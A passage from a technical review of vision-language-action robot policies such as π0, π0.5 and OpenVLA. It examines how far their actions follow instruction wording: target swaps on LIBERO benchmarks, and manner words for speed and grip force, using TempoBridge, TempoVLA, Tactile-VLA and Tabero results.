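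These demonstrations come from a single task, and Zhou and colleagues don't report how often each outcome occurred. The demonstrations with the soup and the empty table also concern vision more than language, since the robot failed to check what was in front of it. Nonsense instructions are an odd test of obedience because they have no correct response, and carrying on with the only task the scene has ever involved may be as sensible as anything else.

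When the instruction asks for a different task, there is a correct response to test for. *LIBERO-PRO* includes tasks that combine familiar parts into new goals, and models that had scored over 90% on the original benchmark scored 0% on some of them. One model could put a bowl on the stove and could turn the stove on, but it consistently failed when a single instruction asked for both.

In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested ten models under seven disturbances, including a moved camera, different lighting, and instructions rewritten in richer language without changing the task. The rewritten instructions lowered success by 25.3 percentage points on average, the second-smallest drop of the seven. Fei and colleagues suspected that the models coped well because they hardly used the text. To check, they replaced the target object in some instructions, for example changing "alphabet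 soup" to "tomato sauce" while both were in view. Success fell almost to zero, and the robot tended to carry out the original task.

The paper's abstract says that models "tend to ignore language instructions completely", which is too strong given the full results. Rewording the instructions lowered OpenVLA's score by 49.7 points, but would not have affected a model that ignored them.

### Asking for something else in the same scene

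Fang and colleagues turned the target replacement into a benchmark, LIBERO-CF (for "counterfactual"). Its 50 tasks are all feasible in scenes laid out like LIBERO's but are rare or absent in the training data for those scenes. In some, the target is an object that used to be part of the background. Others have a different target of the same kind, a longer sequence, or a target that was absent from the fine-tuning data.

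The scoring partly separates choosing the right object from completing the task. The grounding rate is how often the gripper touches the requested object, whether or not the robot then succeeds at the task. Fang and colleagues also record how often the robot touches the object from the original instruction or completes the original task.

| Model | Touches the requested object | Completes the requested task | Touches the old object | Completes the old task |
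|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 4.7% | 0.4% | 83.6% | 78.6% |
| π0 | 28.8% | 9.6% | 63.0% | 45.0% |
| π0.5 | 30.8% | 13.2% | 65.6% | 60.9% |

In these failures, the robots usually completed a task, but not the one requested, so they had more trouble choosing the right task than carrying one out. Removing the text had hurt π0 far more than π0.5, yet π0 was no better at going for the requested object.

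Fang and colleagues then removed the old target from some of the scenes and gave the same instructions. Averaged over the three models, the grounding rate rose from 39.0% to 64.4%, and the success rate from 20% to 40%. So the models could act on many of these instructions, but the old target had been distracting them.

The problem also occurs on real robots. For most of their real scenes, Fang and colleagues recorded 20 demonstrations of one task and one demonstration of each of two others. By the formula above, this leaves about 0.5 bits of uncertainty about the instruction, compared with 1.6 if the numbers were equal. In a scene with three identical white cups in a row, where most of the training was on the middle cup, π0.5 touched the correct cup in only 20% of trials when the instruction specified the left cup and 30% when it specified the right. These figures are rough because each instruction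 had only ten trials. The model did better with two objects that were absent from fine-tuning, completing the task in 50% of trials with a cube and 60% with a basketball. In four of the five failures with the cube, it went for the familiar object instead, so its bias toward the training task hid some of the ability it had kept from pretraining.

In a fruit-picking experiment in *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026), the experimenters changed "pear" to "peach" in the instruction, but the robot still reached for the pear in 10 out of 10 episodes. They also kept the instruction the same and swapped the positions of the target and another fruit. They concluded from the two tests that the policy had memorised the layout.

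Hou and Zhao (2026), in *LangGap*, asked which parts of an instruction fail. They added 59 new tasks to 40 original LIBERO tasks, keeping each scene identical, and ran π0.5 for 20 episodes on each. It completed 93.8% of the original tasks and 21.4% of the new ones. The new tasks involve four kinds of semantic change:

| What changes | Example | Success of π0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| The object | "bowl" becomes "ramekin" | 223 of 760 (29.3%) |
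| The destination | "on the plate" becomes "on the stove" | 0 of 260 |
| The description that picks out one of two similar objects | "to the right of the ramekin" becomes "to the right of the plate" | 11 of 100 |
| The action | "put the bowl" becomes "open the drawer" | 19 of 60 (31.7%) |

Success with a changed object ranged from 0% to 80% depending on the task. The robot opened the middle drawer in 13 of 20 attempts but the bottom drawer in none. Hou and Zhao suspect that the model succeeds when a new instruction happens to resemble something from training.

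They take the score of zero for destinations to mean that the model never redirects its movement to a new place. Their data can't quite establish this, because they recorded only whether the robot succeeded. A robot that carried the bowl towards the stove and dropped it on the way would also score zero.

Published figures for a single model also vary considerably, so no single percentage can describe how well a model follows instructions in general. When researchers asked π0.5 for a different object in LIBERO-Object scenes, it completed the new task in 5.8% of episodes according to Fang and colleagues and in 37.7% according to Hou and Zhao. Much of the difference presumably comes from the choice of objects.

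### Where the words do decide

The choice of scene greatly affects the result of an instruction swap, which would not happen if VLAs simply ignored language. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) describes a comparison of LIBERO suites over 21,350 episodes with OpenVLA-OFT. In each case the experimenters fixed the starting state, gave the robot the instruction for another task that was possible in the same scene, and checked which task it completed.

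In the Goal suite, the robot carried out the new instruction in 97% of episodes. In the Object suite, it did so in 0 to 1% and completed the scene's usual task in 97 to 100%. π0.5 also followed the new instruction in 97% of Goal episodes, but in the Object suite it completed the requested task in 28% of episodes, the usual task in 30%, and neither in 42%. So π0.5 kept some tendency to use the instruction even though its fine-tuning data made it redundant, which the information bound allows.

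The 97% comes from a test in which every instruction was one of the ten the model had trained on in the same scene, so the robot only had to tell ten familiar sentences apart. When Hou and Zhao gave π0.5 nine new instructions in Goal scenes, it succeeded 30.0% of the time. Some of the new tasks may have required movements it had not practised, but the gap suggests that the model can match a familiar sentence to its task far more reliably than it can follow a new request made of known words.

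The effect of scrambled text also varies widely between suites. When OpenVLA-OFT received gibberish or an empty instruction, it still succeeded in 97 to 100% of Object episodes. In the Goal suite it completed the requested task in only 10 to 13% of episodes, because it performed a default task such as turning on the stove. Jiang and colleagues found that random sentences lowered success in every suite for all four models they tested. The success rate of π0.5 fell from 98.0% to 11.7% on Goal, but only from 98.2% to 64.9% on Object.

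Adding irrelevant text to a command can lower a robot's success rate and make it do things nobody asked for. In *Bring the Apple, Not the Sofa*, Moskalenko, Pugacheva and colleagues (2026) put irrelevant remarks before or after LIBERO commands, as in "nostalgia strikes after dinner put the wine bottle on top of the cabinet". On the Goal suite, π0's success fell from 91.5% to 77.9% with remarks of three to five words, and to 44.8% with seven to ten words. On the Object suite, the longer remarks lowered success only from 97.5% to 84.9%. When a long irrelevant remark came before the command to turn on the stove, π0 picked up a cup, which it had not done without the remark.

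*InstructMove* (2026) adds some positive evidence outside LIBERO. In 100 fixed scenes with unfamiliar objects of known kinds, π0.5 could use a valid description to find a newly named target. But when one object stood out or only one action was feasible, the model sometimes acted the same whether the instruction named the target, said only "object", named something absent, or was empty. Wulff and Cangelosi likewise warn that LIBERO's constrained layouts may lead researchers to underestimate how sensitive these models are to language.

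The contrast between suites fits the information bound, but it is only a correlation, since the suites also differ in other ways. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* also reports an attempt to show the cause directly. The experimenters fine-tuned OpenVLA on the Goal suite twice, once with a coloured square in the corner of every image and once without. Each of the ten tasks had its own colour, so the square identified the task and made the instruction redundant.

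The robot kept following the instruction after training with the squares, which suggests that redundancy alone doesn't make models ignore language. When the square and the instruction disagreed, the robot followed the instruction in 92% of episodes, against 93% for the version trained without squares. The proposed explanation is that the pretrained model could already map instructions to actions, which reduced the training error before the model could learn to use the square. The layout in the Object suite would have had the same advantage, because the image encoder already represented it. The experiment doesn't rule out another explanation, that a small square is hard to learn from in 15,005 steps of light fine-tuning. In either case, redundancy makes the scene shortcut possible but doesn't guarantee that a model will use it.

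### When in a task the words matter

Most of these tests change the instruction before the robot starts and score the whole episode. That score can hide when a word matters, which may be only briefly. Dong and colleagues (2026) tested VLAs with instructions in other languages. According to the summary in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, translation reduced success by 30 to 50%, and the models were sensitive to it mainly at particular steps of the episode.

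The information bound suggests why. In the scene with six equally likely requests, the picture leaves 2.6 bits of uncertainty about the instruction before the arm moves. Once the hand in a demonstration is directly above the mug, the instruction almost certainly concerns the mug, so the uncertainty is close to zero. Training therefore rewards a model for using the target word at the start of the reach but does little to reward using it later, even in a dataset with many tasks per scene.

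*Causeway* (2026) measured how much changing the instruction affects a robot's movement at fixed points along its approach to an object. At each point, the experimenters ran the policy once with the original instruction and once with a different one, then computed the distance between the average movements in the two action chunks. The new instruction always changed the model's internal representation of the text, but its effect on the action weakened as the hand got closer to the original object.

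A robot with this weakness is hard to redirect. In *Heed* (2026), π0.5 completed 561 of 630 episodes when the instruction stayed the same. When the instruction changed partway, it completed the new task in only 18 of 2,160 episodes. It finished only the old task in 631 and neither task in 1,511. For another policy in the study, a very early change worked in about a third of episodes, and later changes worked in fewer than 5%.

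Part of this failure may have more to do with movement than with language. A robot that switches tasks partway through has to start the new one with its hand in an unusual place, perhaps already holding something, and the demonstrations it learned from rarely show how to continue from there. In *Causeway*, after the robot had finished one task, its success rate on a second ranged from 3% to 50%. The rate was lower the further the hand's angle at the end of the first task was from the angle needed for the next object (a correlation of −0.80). The comparison of action chunks at a fixed point avoids some of this difficulty because the robot only has to change direction, not complete the new task.

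A manner word such as "gently" matters at a different time from a word that names the target. Once the hand is above a plate, its position shows which plate the instruction meant, but not necessarily whether the mug should land softly. If the training labels varied in whether they asked for a soft landing, "gently" would keep adding information until contact, after "plate" had stopped. Swapping one plate for the other in the instruction can't test whether a model uses "gently" at that point, because the test requires measuring how the robot moves.

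## Whether "quickly", "slowly" and "carefully" change a robot's speed

Speed is the easiest aspect of manner to test. A simulator records the gripper's position at every step, so measuring speed takes no extra sensor, and "quickly" and "slowly" should change it in opposite directions. Lee and colleagues found that these two words barely affect an unmodified π0.5. They then made the model's movements follow the words by adding a small external program, TempoBridge.

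### How to score a tempo word

Lee and colleagues used 40 LIBERO tasks. In 27 of them the robot does two things in turn, so one instruction can contain both words, as in "quickly pick up the object, then slowly place it on the target". Each of these tasks also had an instruction with the words in the opposite order. A successful run passed if the gripper was faster on average during the part that the instruction said to do "quickly". The other 13 tasks have only one part, so Lee and colleagues compared separate runs with "quickly" and "slowly" that began from the same state with the same random seed.

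The unmodified π0.5 scored 52.6% on the roughly 740 of its 800 runs that were included in the comparison. If those runs were independent, chance alone would produce a score at least this far from 50% about one time in six.

A robot can score near 50% even if the words affect its speed. Suppose a robot normally reaches for an object at 0.20 metres per second and carries it at 0.14, and each tempo word changes its speed by 10% (these numbers are invented). When told to reach quickly and carry slowly, it reaches at 0.22 and carries at about 0.13, so it passes. When told to reach slowly and carry quickly, it reaches at 0.18 and carries at about 0.15, so it fails because the reach is still faster. It scores 50% although it obeyed every word. The adherence formula would detect the effect because it compares the same part of the movement under both words, and the reach speeds differ by 0.04 metres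 per second.

The single-part tasks avoid this problem, and the results do not rule out a weak effect. π0.5 scored 57.8% on the Goal suite and between 48.9% and 54.4% on the others. In a larger test with other expressions, such as "rapidly" and "at a slower pace", it again did best on Goal, with 61.2%. Goal is also the suite in which π0.5 follows target words most reliably. Any effect is too small or too irregular to help someone who wants the robot to slow down.

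Instructions about the path of the hand have similarly little effect. Tcheng and Zhu (2026), in *Behavioral Steering of Vision-Language-Action Models in the Low-Parameter Regime*, put the word "high" in front of the instructions for OpenVLA-OFT and measured how high the robot carried a bowl. The height rose by only about 2 millimetres, or 0.09 of its normal spread between runs, but the robot carried the bowl 12 to 13 centimetres higher after they trained 256 extra parameters with a reward for height. After this training, it still completed 92% of the runs on those tasks, but its success on eight other tasks fell from 96% to 24%. Adding "high" produced odd English ("High put the bowl on the plate"), so a better phrase might have had more effect.

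In *Do VLAs Really Follow Instructions?*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) reran failed episodes with a correction, such as an instruction to move lower or further left, and then with the opposite correction. Across five VLAs, the hand moved further in the requested direction in 53.5% of 581 episodes. The figure rose to 84.4% after they retrained the models on the same kind of demonstrations, with a new sentence for each segment describing how the robot moves. The original labels were therefore probably a large part of why the models failed to follow corrections.

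The improvement did not extend to kinds of instruction that were rare in the new labels, such as which end of a carrot to grasp. The new labels are also unlikely to help with "gently", because Park and colleagues generated them with a language model prompted to leave out gentleness unless the source annotations mentioned it.

### How TempoBridge turns a word into a speed

TempoBridge first passes the instruction through π0.5's backbone, with no camera image and all weights frozen. To build a detector for tempo words, Lee and colleagues took 30 instructions from LIBERO tasks outside the test set and wrote each one twice, once with "quickly" in front and once with "slowly". They recorded the added word's vector after the backbone's twelfth layer, scaled every vector to the same length, and averaged the 30 vectors for each word to get one prototype for "fast" and one for "slow".

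For a new instruction, the program compares each token's vector with both prototypes. It uses cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. A token counts as "fast" if it is more similar to the fast prototype than to the slow one and if the similarity exceeds a threshold:

τ = ½ · (average similarity of "quickly" + average similarity of ordinary tokens)

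If "quickly" averaged 0.9 and ordinary tokens averaged 0.3 (again invented numbers), the threshold would be 0.6. The rule for "slow" has the same form. If no token passes either threshold, the robot moves at its normal speed. If the instruction contains both tempos, the program takes them in the order they occur, without working out which verb each one modifies.

For a two-part instruction, TempoBridge also has to detect when the first part is over. A small recurrent network, which carries information forward from one step to the next, receives the backbone's image features and the robot's position and gripper state. Each time π0.5 computes a new action chunk, the network estimates the probability h that the robot is now passing from the first part to the second. The probability that the change has happened by step r is

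Fᵣ = 1 − (1 − h₀)(1 − h₁) … (1 − hᵣ)

Once F reaches 0.5, the program applies the second tempo for the rest of the run. Lee and colleagues trained this network on 40 existing demonstrations after marking the interval in which each change occurred. Neither the network nor the detector needed recordings of robots moving at different speeds.

TempoBridge's last step multiplies the position changes in π0.5's action chunk by 1.3 for "fast" and by 0.7 for "slow". It does not change the rotation or gripper commands. Lee and colleagues chose both numbers by hand and used them for every task.

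With TempoBridge, the robot passed the tempo test in 89.7% of the comparable successful runs. It completed 92.9% of the tasks, compared with 93.6% without TempoBridge. The median ratio between the fast and slow speeds was 1.58, which is substantial but smaller than the ratio of the two multipliers (1.86), because the arm doesn't track every command exactly and π0.5 keeps replanning from the arm's current position. Success fell mainly on the long tasks, from 91.5% to 87.0%.

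Lee and colleagues repeated the test on a real arm, an xArm6, which had to put a mug on a coaster, put an apple in a basket and drop a block into a box. They analysed 120 successful runs, half of them with TempoBridge. With TempoBridge, the median speed in all three tasks was higher in the part with "quickly", and swapping the two words reversed the order of the speeds. Without it, the changes were smaller and less consistent. Success rates were about 90% with and without TempoBridge.

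### What the original policy contributes

These results narrow down why the unmodified π0.5 barely responds to tempo words. The detector finds the difference between "quickly" and "slowly" in the backbone, so robot training did not erase it. The arm can also complete most of these tasks faster or slower than usual. π0.5 lacks a reliable connection between the word and the speed, which TempoBridge supplies from outside the model.

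That connection is a rule written by people. If they swapped the two multipliers, "quickly" would slow the robot down, and the detector would work as before. So the experiment shows that π0.5 encodes the word, and that π0.5 and TempoBridge together follow the instruction. It gives no evidence that the encoded word affects the commands π0.5 produces by itself. Testing that requires changing the model's internal states, as Häon and colleagues did with neurons associated with "slow" and "fast".

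π0.5 does contribute some knowledge of language. The detector was built from only two words, but it classified "rapidly" and "swiftly" as fast 98.3% of the time and "at a slower pace" as slow 95.0% of the time. Nobody had told the program that these expressions resemble "quickly" and "slowly", so the similarity must come from the backbone. When the instructions used these expressions and "carefully", the robot passed the tempo test in 80.1% of comparable runs, against 53.5% without TempoBridge. A list of synonyms could have recognised the same expressions, however, and Lee and colleagues didn't include one as a comparison. Their results therefore don't show how much the backbone adds to a dictionary.

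### Training a model to accept a speed

A VLA normally moves at about the speed of its demonstrations. *Realtime-VLA V2* (2026) calls this a practical bottleneck, because human demonstrations tend to be slow. Most work on speed therefore aims to make robots faster. *RePace* (2026) compares five earlier methods, which set the speed according to the complexity of the motion, the model's prediction errors, a factor chosen by the user, or the output of a second model. None of them uses a manner word in the task instruction to set the speed.

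One of the five can also slow a robot down. In *TempoVLA*, Jing, Nie and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned π0.5 on copies of its demonstrations at several speeds. To make a copy, their software writes the desired speed as a fraction q/p, adds up the movement in q consecutive commands, and divides the total into p equal steps. For a speed of 1.5, or 3/2, movements of 4, 5 and 3 millimetres become two movements of 6 millimetres, so the robot covers the same distance in two steps instead of three. The software never merges commands from before and after the gripper opens or closes, or from before and after a sharp change of direction.

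By default, the model receives the speed in a sentence before the ordinary instruction, such as "Perform the task at 1.5x speed". Jing and colleagues also tried feeding the number directly into the action expert, and giving the model a set of learned vectors for each speed. The three versions completed 96.8%, 96.8% and 96.5% of LIBERO tasks, and took nearly the same number of steps as one another at each speed setting.

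Text can control the speed of π0.5 if the training data make the text useful for predicting the commands. In the original demonstrations, the text contained no information about speed. In the altered ones, the same scene and task are paired with commands of different sizes, and the model can tell which size is correct only from the speed sentence. The information bound from the instruction swaps therefore also applies to manner.

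But the speed sentence may work only as a code. Jing and colleagues tested each policy at the speeds it was trained on, so the model could have learned a separate response to each number. The learned vectors, which have no meaning in English, worked just as well. The experiment doesn't show that the model uses what it learned about speed from web text, and they didn't test whether "slowly" would work in place of "0.75x".

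The robot also has a maximum speed that no command can raise. Jing and colleagues trained one policy on a very wide range of speeds and measured the actual speed by how many steps a successful run took, relative to the number at normal speed:

| Requested speed | Actual speed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25× | 0.28× | 75.8% |
| 0.5× | 0.53× | 92.8% |
| 1× | 1.00× | 96.6% |
| 1.5× | 1.36× | 96.6% |
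| 2× | 1.60× | 88.3% |
| 2.5× | 1.58× | 72.8% |
| 3× | 1.54× | 56.0% |
| 4× | 1.63× | 34.3% |

When the requested speed rises above 2×, the actual speed stays at about 1.6× and the robot generally fails more often. Jing and colleagues attribute the limit to the low-level controller, which cannot carry out such large movements in one step. The gap between the requested and actual movement did grow, from 3.8 centimetres at normal speed to 14.6 at 4×, but it grew almost in proportion to the request over the whole range, so it doesn't by itself explain why the speed levels off where it does. Extra steps to correct failed first attempts probably also limit the speed.

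In tests on a real Franka arm at moderate speeds, requests for 0.75×, 1.25× and 1.5× produced 0.63×, 1.29× and 1.48×. Any test of manner words on a robot should therefore first establish what speeds the arm can reach. If the arm is already near its limit, "quickly" cannot have much effect, however well the model uses the word.

The speed can also change during a task. Jing and colleagues had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that accepts images, choose a speed for every second action chunk on the Franka arm. They gave it two camera views and asked it to judge which phase of the task the robot was in. The prompt did not include the user's instruction, so a request to move slowly could not have influenced GPT-4o's choice. The researchers instructed GPT-4o to use 1.5× most of the time, but it mostly chose 1× or 1.25×.

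### Speed and quality labels in π0.7

Physical Intelligence's π0.7 accepts labels for speed, quality and mistakes in its prompt. In an example from Ai and colleagues, "Speed: 8000. Quality: 5. Mistake: false." follows the task and the current step. The speed label is the length of the whole episode in time steps, rounded to the nearest 500, so a higher number means a slower episode. On a robot that runs at 50 steps per second, 8,000 steps take 2 minutes and 40 seconds. The quality label is a score from 1 to 5 that people assign to each recording, and the mistake label indicates whether the robot makes a mistake in the segment.

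The purpose of the labels is to let the model learn from poor recordings without imitating them. During training it sees slow, clumsy and failed episodes, each labelled as such. When the robot works, Ai and colleagues ask for the best kind: quality 5, no mistakes, and a length that only the fastest 15% of the recorded episodes for that task would match or beat. They can also strengthen the labels' influence by a method called classifier-free guidance. In simplified form, with v for the movement direction the model predicts,

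guided v = v(with labels) + β · [v(with labels) − v(without labels)]

where β is between 1.3 and 2.2. The term in brackets is the model's sensitivity to the labels. If they had no effect on the movement, it would be zero and the guidance would do nothing.

The measured benefit of the labels is higher throughput, the number of successes per hour. A version of π0.7 trained without them had lower throughput on all the tasks in the comparison, which included making espresso, building boxes and folding laundry. In a separate laundry experiment, Ai and colleagues trained eight models on four datasets, which ranged from the best 30% of the recordings to all of them. The models trained with labels kept improving as weaker recordings were added, while more data could make the models trained without labels worse.

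These results show that the labels as a group are useful, but they don't isolate the effect of the speed label. The comparison removes all three labels at once, and throughput can rise because a robot fails less often or because it moves faster. Since the labels in the evaluation always specify fast, high-quality work, the results don't show whether a higher number would slow the arm down. A direct test would keep the model and the other labels fixed, change "Speed: 4000" to "Speed: 8000", and measure the gripper's speed.

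Even a strong effect in that test would not show that the robot obeys "slowly". A recorded episode can be long because the operator moved slowly throughout or because they dropped the object and tried again. Ai and colleagues note that faster episodes often contain fewer mistakes. A request for a long episode might therefore produce hesitation and repeated attempts instead of slow, steady movement, unless the other two labels prevent it.

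### Whether "carefully" should mean "slowly"

TempoBridge's detector classified "carefully" as slow only 57.9% of the time. Lee and colleagues suggest that the word's connection with speed is too indirect, but the low figure may not be a mistake, since the word is more about risk than speed. They count "carefully" as obeyed if the robot slows down, which is easy to measure but is only one way of being careful.

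The speed measure is also poorly suited to "carefully". It covers the middle half of each movement and ignores the beginning and end, when the gripper closes on an object or puts it down. Most people would call a robot careful if it crossed the table at normal speed and slowed down for the last few centimetres before contact, but the measure might show no change. LIBERO's success conditions also give no credit for avoiding a spill or a knock along the way.

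Moving slowly throughout a task can make a robot less reliable. In Jing and colleagues' simulations, the success rate fell from 96.6% at normal speed to 75.8% at a quarter of that speed. The gripper repeatedly made small movements around the object without grasping it, and allowing more time did not always help. The highest success rates in their main experiments came at 1.25× or 1.5× normal speed, which Jing and colleagues attribute to the removal of pauses that human operators had left in the demonstrations.

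Their real-robot results suggest that the timing of slow movement matters more than the amount. When GPT-4o set the speed, the robot was 1.21 times as fast on average as at a constant normal speed, and it succeeded in 96% of runs rather than 88%. Each condition had only ten runs on each of five tasks, so the difference is four successes (48 against 44), which is weak evidence. The results do show that a robot can move faster overall without losing reliability if it slows down for alignment and contact.

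A fairer test of "carefully" might put a full cup on the route to the plate. The experimenter would run the same scene with and without the word, and record how much liquid spills, how far the arm stays from the cup, and how fast it moves near the cup and elsewhere. If the robot spilled less with "carefully" in the instruction, the word would have worked, even if the average speed stayed the same.

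## Whether "softly" and "gently" change the force a robot applies

TempoBridge could slow a robot down by multiplying its position changes by 0.7. Most VLAs can't be made to press more softly in a similar way, because they don't output a force value. "Gently" can change the contact force only if the robot's commands can encode the difference, however well the backbone represents the meaning of the word.

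### Why "close" is always the same command

Most open robot datasets record the gripper as simply open or closed. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Tabero*, a simulated benchmark for gentle handling, explain how such a command becomes a force. The gripper's controller behaves like a spring with a damper. Once the fingers have stopped against an object, the force is roughly

F ≈ K · δ

where K is the stiffness of the spring and δ is the distance by which the target position lies inside the object. The command "close" puts the target at zero width, so δ is the width of the object. At a stiffness of 2,000 newtons per metre, the default in *Tabero*, an object 20 millimetres wide would get 40 newtons and one 40 millimetres wide would get 80, whatever the instruction. When Wu and colleagues replayed human demonstrations of ten LIBERO tasks at this stiffness, the average grip ranged from 23 to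 90 newtons, depending on the task.

A model that outputs a continuous gripper width could in principle grip softly by setting a target slightly narrower than the object. At the same stiffness, a target 1 millimetre narrower gives 2 newtons, but misjudging the object's width by 1 millimetre also changes the force by 2 newtons. The force at first contact depends mostly on the damping and on how fast the fingers close, so a robot that obeys "slowly" might also touch things more softly, though it would still squeeze just as hard afterwards.

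### A force channel and its controller

Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Tactile-VLA*, extended π0 with a force channel. Their model receives readings from touch sensors on the fingers, and each of its commands contains a target force as well as a target position. A controller compares the target force with the measured one and corrects the position:

P = P_target + K · (F_target − F_measured)

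Here, K is how far the controller moves the target position for each newton of error. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the target force is 3 newtons, the sensors measure 1, and K is 0.5 millimetres per newton. The controller moves the target position 1 millimetre further into the surface. It ignores errors below a threshold to keep the motion smooth.

Engineers call this hybrid position-force control. The motors still follow positions, but the positions now depend on a requested force. Huang and colleagues use two such corrections in parallel. One moves the whole hand to control how hard it pushes, and the other changes the gripper's width to control how hard it squeezes. *ForceVLA2* (2026) describes another model with both kinds of output and a dataset of 1,000 recordings of tasks such as wiping, pressing and assembling.

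The model learns the target force by imitation, as it learns positions, so the demonstrations must include force data. Ordinary remote control is poorly suited to collecting this data because the operator usually can't feel the contact, so Huang and colleagues had people demonstrate with a handheld gripper fitted with touch sensors.

### Two force words and a USB plug

In 100 demonstrations, someone pulled out a USB plug and inserted it softly into another socket. In another 100, someone did the same but inserted it hard. The label of each demonstration included the force word. A further 100 demonstrations showed the same movements with a power charger, and their labels had no force words. The table gives the force each model applied, in newtons. π0-fast is a variant of π0.

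| Task and word | π0 | π0-fast | Tactile-VLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| USB, "softly" (in training) | 2.41 | 2.61 | 0.51 |
| USB, "hard" (in training) | 2.68 | 2.33 | 2.57 |
| USB, "gently" (new word) | 2.35 | 2.79 | 0.75 |
| USB, "firmly" (new word) | 2.72 | 2.45 | 1.98 |
| USB, "rigidly" (new word) | 2.53 | 2.26 | 2.42 |
| USB, "harder" (new word) | 2.29 | 2.58 | 2.94 |
| Charger, "softly" (no force words in training) | 6.61 | 7.37 | 4.68 |
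| Charger, "hard" (no force words in training) | 5.69 | 6.42 | 9.13 |

With the USB plug, Tactile-VLA pushed with five times as much force when the instruction contained "hard" as when it contained "softly". The two baselines' forces varied by about half a newton from word to word, in no consistent direction. With the charger, both baselines pushed almost 1 newton harder for "softly" than for "hard".

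Huang and colleagues don't say whether they fine-tuned the baselines on the same demonstrations with the same force words. If they didn't, the comparison mixes the effect of the force channel with the effect of training on those words. They also don't report how many trials each average force covers, or how much the force varied between trials. Tactile-VLA completed the USB task in only 35% of attempts, and it isn't clear whether the averages include the failures, in which the plug may have met a different resistance. The words seem to have had no effect on the baselines, so the differences between the baselines' forces for different words give a rough measure of the noise. By that measure, Tactile-VLA's gap of 1.23 newtons between "gently" and "firmly" is probably real.

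Nothing in the charger demonstrations connected a word with a force, yet "softly" still produced less force than "hard". The order of the two words therefore transferred to the new task, but the amounts of force did not. The robot pushed the charger with 4.68 newtons for "softly", nearly twice the force it had used for "hard" with the USB plug. The ratio between the forces for the two words also fell, from 5 to about 2.

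This may well be the right behaviour. A charger probably needs more force than a USB plug, and a robot that pushed it with 0.51 newtons might never get it in. On the earlier account of "slowly", a manner word sets a quantity relative to what is normal for the act, and 4.68 newtons is less than the 5.7 to 7.4 that the baselines used. But the relevant comparison is with Tactile-VLA's own normal force, and Huang and colleagues report no charger trials without a force word. We therefore can't tell whether "softly" reduced the force, or whether "hard" increased it and "softly" did nothing.

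The charger test also used only words from the USB training, and the new words were tested only on the USB plug, so no test paired a new word such as "gently" with the charger, a task without force labels. The two tasks involve similar movements, so the transfer could come from a fairly crude mechanism in which "softly" lowers the force output and "hard" raises it, whatever the robot is holding.

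### Firm and gentle grips in simulation

*Tabero* includes a model trained on force words but without a force channel, a baseline that *Tactile-VLA* leaves uncertain. Wu and colleagues replayed LIBERO demonstrations in another simulator with touch sensors on the gripper. They varied the force by changing the gripper's stiffness, so a firm and a gentle recording can follow the same path. They put "firmly" or "tightly" in the labels of firm recordings and "gently" or "softly" in those of gentle ones.

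Most of the training experiments use nine tasks from LIBERO's Object suite. The suite's original instructions are redundant, but *Tabero* gives each task a firm and a gentle version, which adds about one bit of uncertainty, all of it over which manner word is used.

| Model and training data | Grip, firm | Grip, gentle | Success, firm | Success, gentle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-or-closed gripper, no force channel | 35.8 N | 34.6 N | 86% | 87% |
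| Force channel, gentle recordings at 25% stiffness | 31.3 N | 8.5 N | 87% | 79% |
| Force channel, gentle recordings at 10% stiffness | 32.4 N | 3.7 N | 86% | 52% |

The model with the open-or-closed gripper gripped equally hard under firm and gentle instructions, but this result doesn't show whether it understood them. The firm and gentle recordings differed in the gripper's stiffness, but the logged commands were "open" and "close" in both, so the word could not help to predict them. During the tests, the stiffness stayed at 100%, so the model could not have gripped more gently even if it had understood "gently".

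With the force channel, the word changed the average grip by a factor of almost nine in the harder version of the experiment, but the robot completed only 52% of the gentle tasks. Very soft grips also caused failures when Wu and colleagues replayed the human demonstrations. Across all ten Object tasks, 84% of replays succeeded at full stiffness and 73% at a tenth of it. In LIBERO's Spatial suite, where the robot moves bowls, success fell from 42% to 7%. A benchmark that counts only completed tasks would rank the model that didn't respond to "gently" (87%) far above the one that did.

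### Force targets matter more than touch

*Tabero* emphasises touch, stating that removing tactile feedback leads to a complete failure of force modulation. But the model it refers to is the one with the open-or-closed gripper, which also lacked force targets. The paper's ablation, in which versions of the model were trained with parts missing, separates the effects of touch and force targets. The touch input in the ablation is the movement of small markers on the fingertips' soft surface.

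| Touch input to the model | Training on force targets | Grip, firm | Grip, gentle | Success, firm | Success, gentle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 0.0 N | 0.0 N | 0% | 0% |
| Yes | No | 2.9 N | 2.0 N | 40% | 1% |
| No | Yes | 30.4 N | 3.1 N | 82% | 45% |
| Yes | Yes | 32.4 N | 3.7 N | 86% | 52% |

In a model that learned force targets but received no touch signals, the difference in force between firm and gentle instructions was 27.3 newtons. Adding touch signals raised the difference to 28.7 newtons. With touch signals but no force targets, the difference was less than 1 newton and the grip was too weak for most tasks. The grip was probably weak because Wu and colleagues gave the force outputs no weight in the loss for versions without force targets, so training never corrected those outputs.

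*Tacinf* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by largely the same team, reprints these results but now attributes the main gains to force targets and the controller that executes them. It also points out that "no touch input" applies only to the network, because the controller uses the measured fingertip forces in every version. In separate tests, objects slipped from the gripper when the team switched off the force correction or removed a term that raises the requested grip force in advance.

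The robot needs to sense force to apply the force the model specifies, but the model hardly needs touch input to work out how much force "gently" means. Adding touch input raised the success rate for "gently" from 45% to 52% in the best version, but lowered it to 31% in a version that fed the force readings into the network at a different point.

### "Lightly" and "forcefully"

Wu and colleagues then tried two words that had not occurred in training. The best model gripped with 14.5 newtons for "lightly" and 18.1 for "forcefully", which they describe as intermediate forces that match the words' meanings. "Forcefully" did produce the stronger grip, but only by 3.6 newtons, and its force was only halfway between the gentle grip (3.7) and the firm one (32.4). Most people would expect "forcefully" to mean at least as much force as "firmly".

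Two other versions of the model did no better. One averaged 10.6 newtons for "lightly" and 11.8 for "forcefully", and the other averaged 9.5 and 11.0. In both, the force for "forcefully" was closer to the gentle grip than to the firm one. The averages don't show whether the robot used a medium grip every time or a firm grip in some runs and a gentle one in others.

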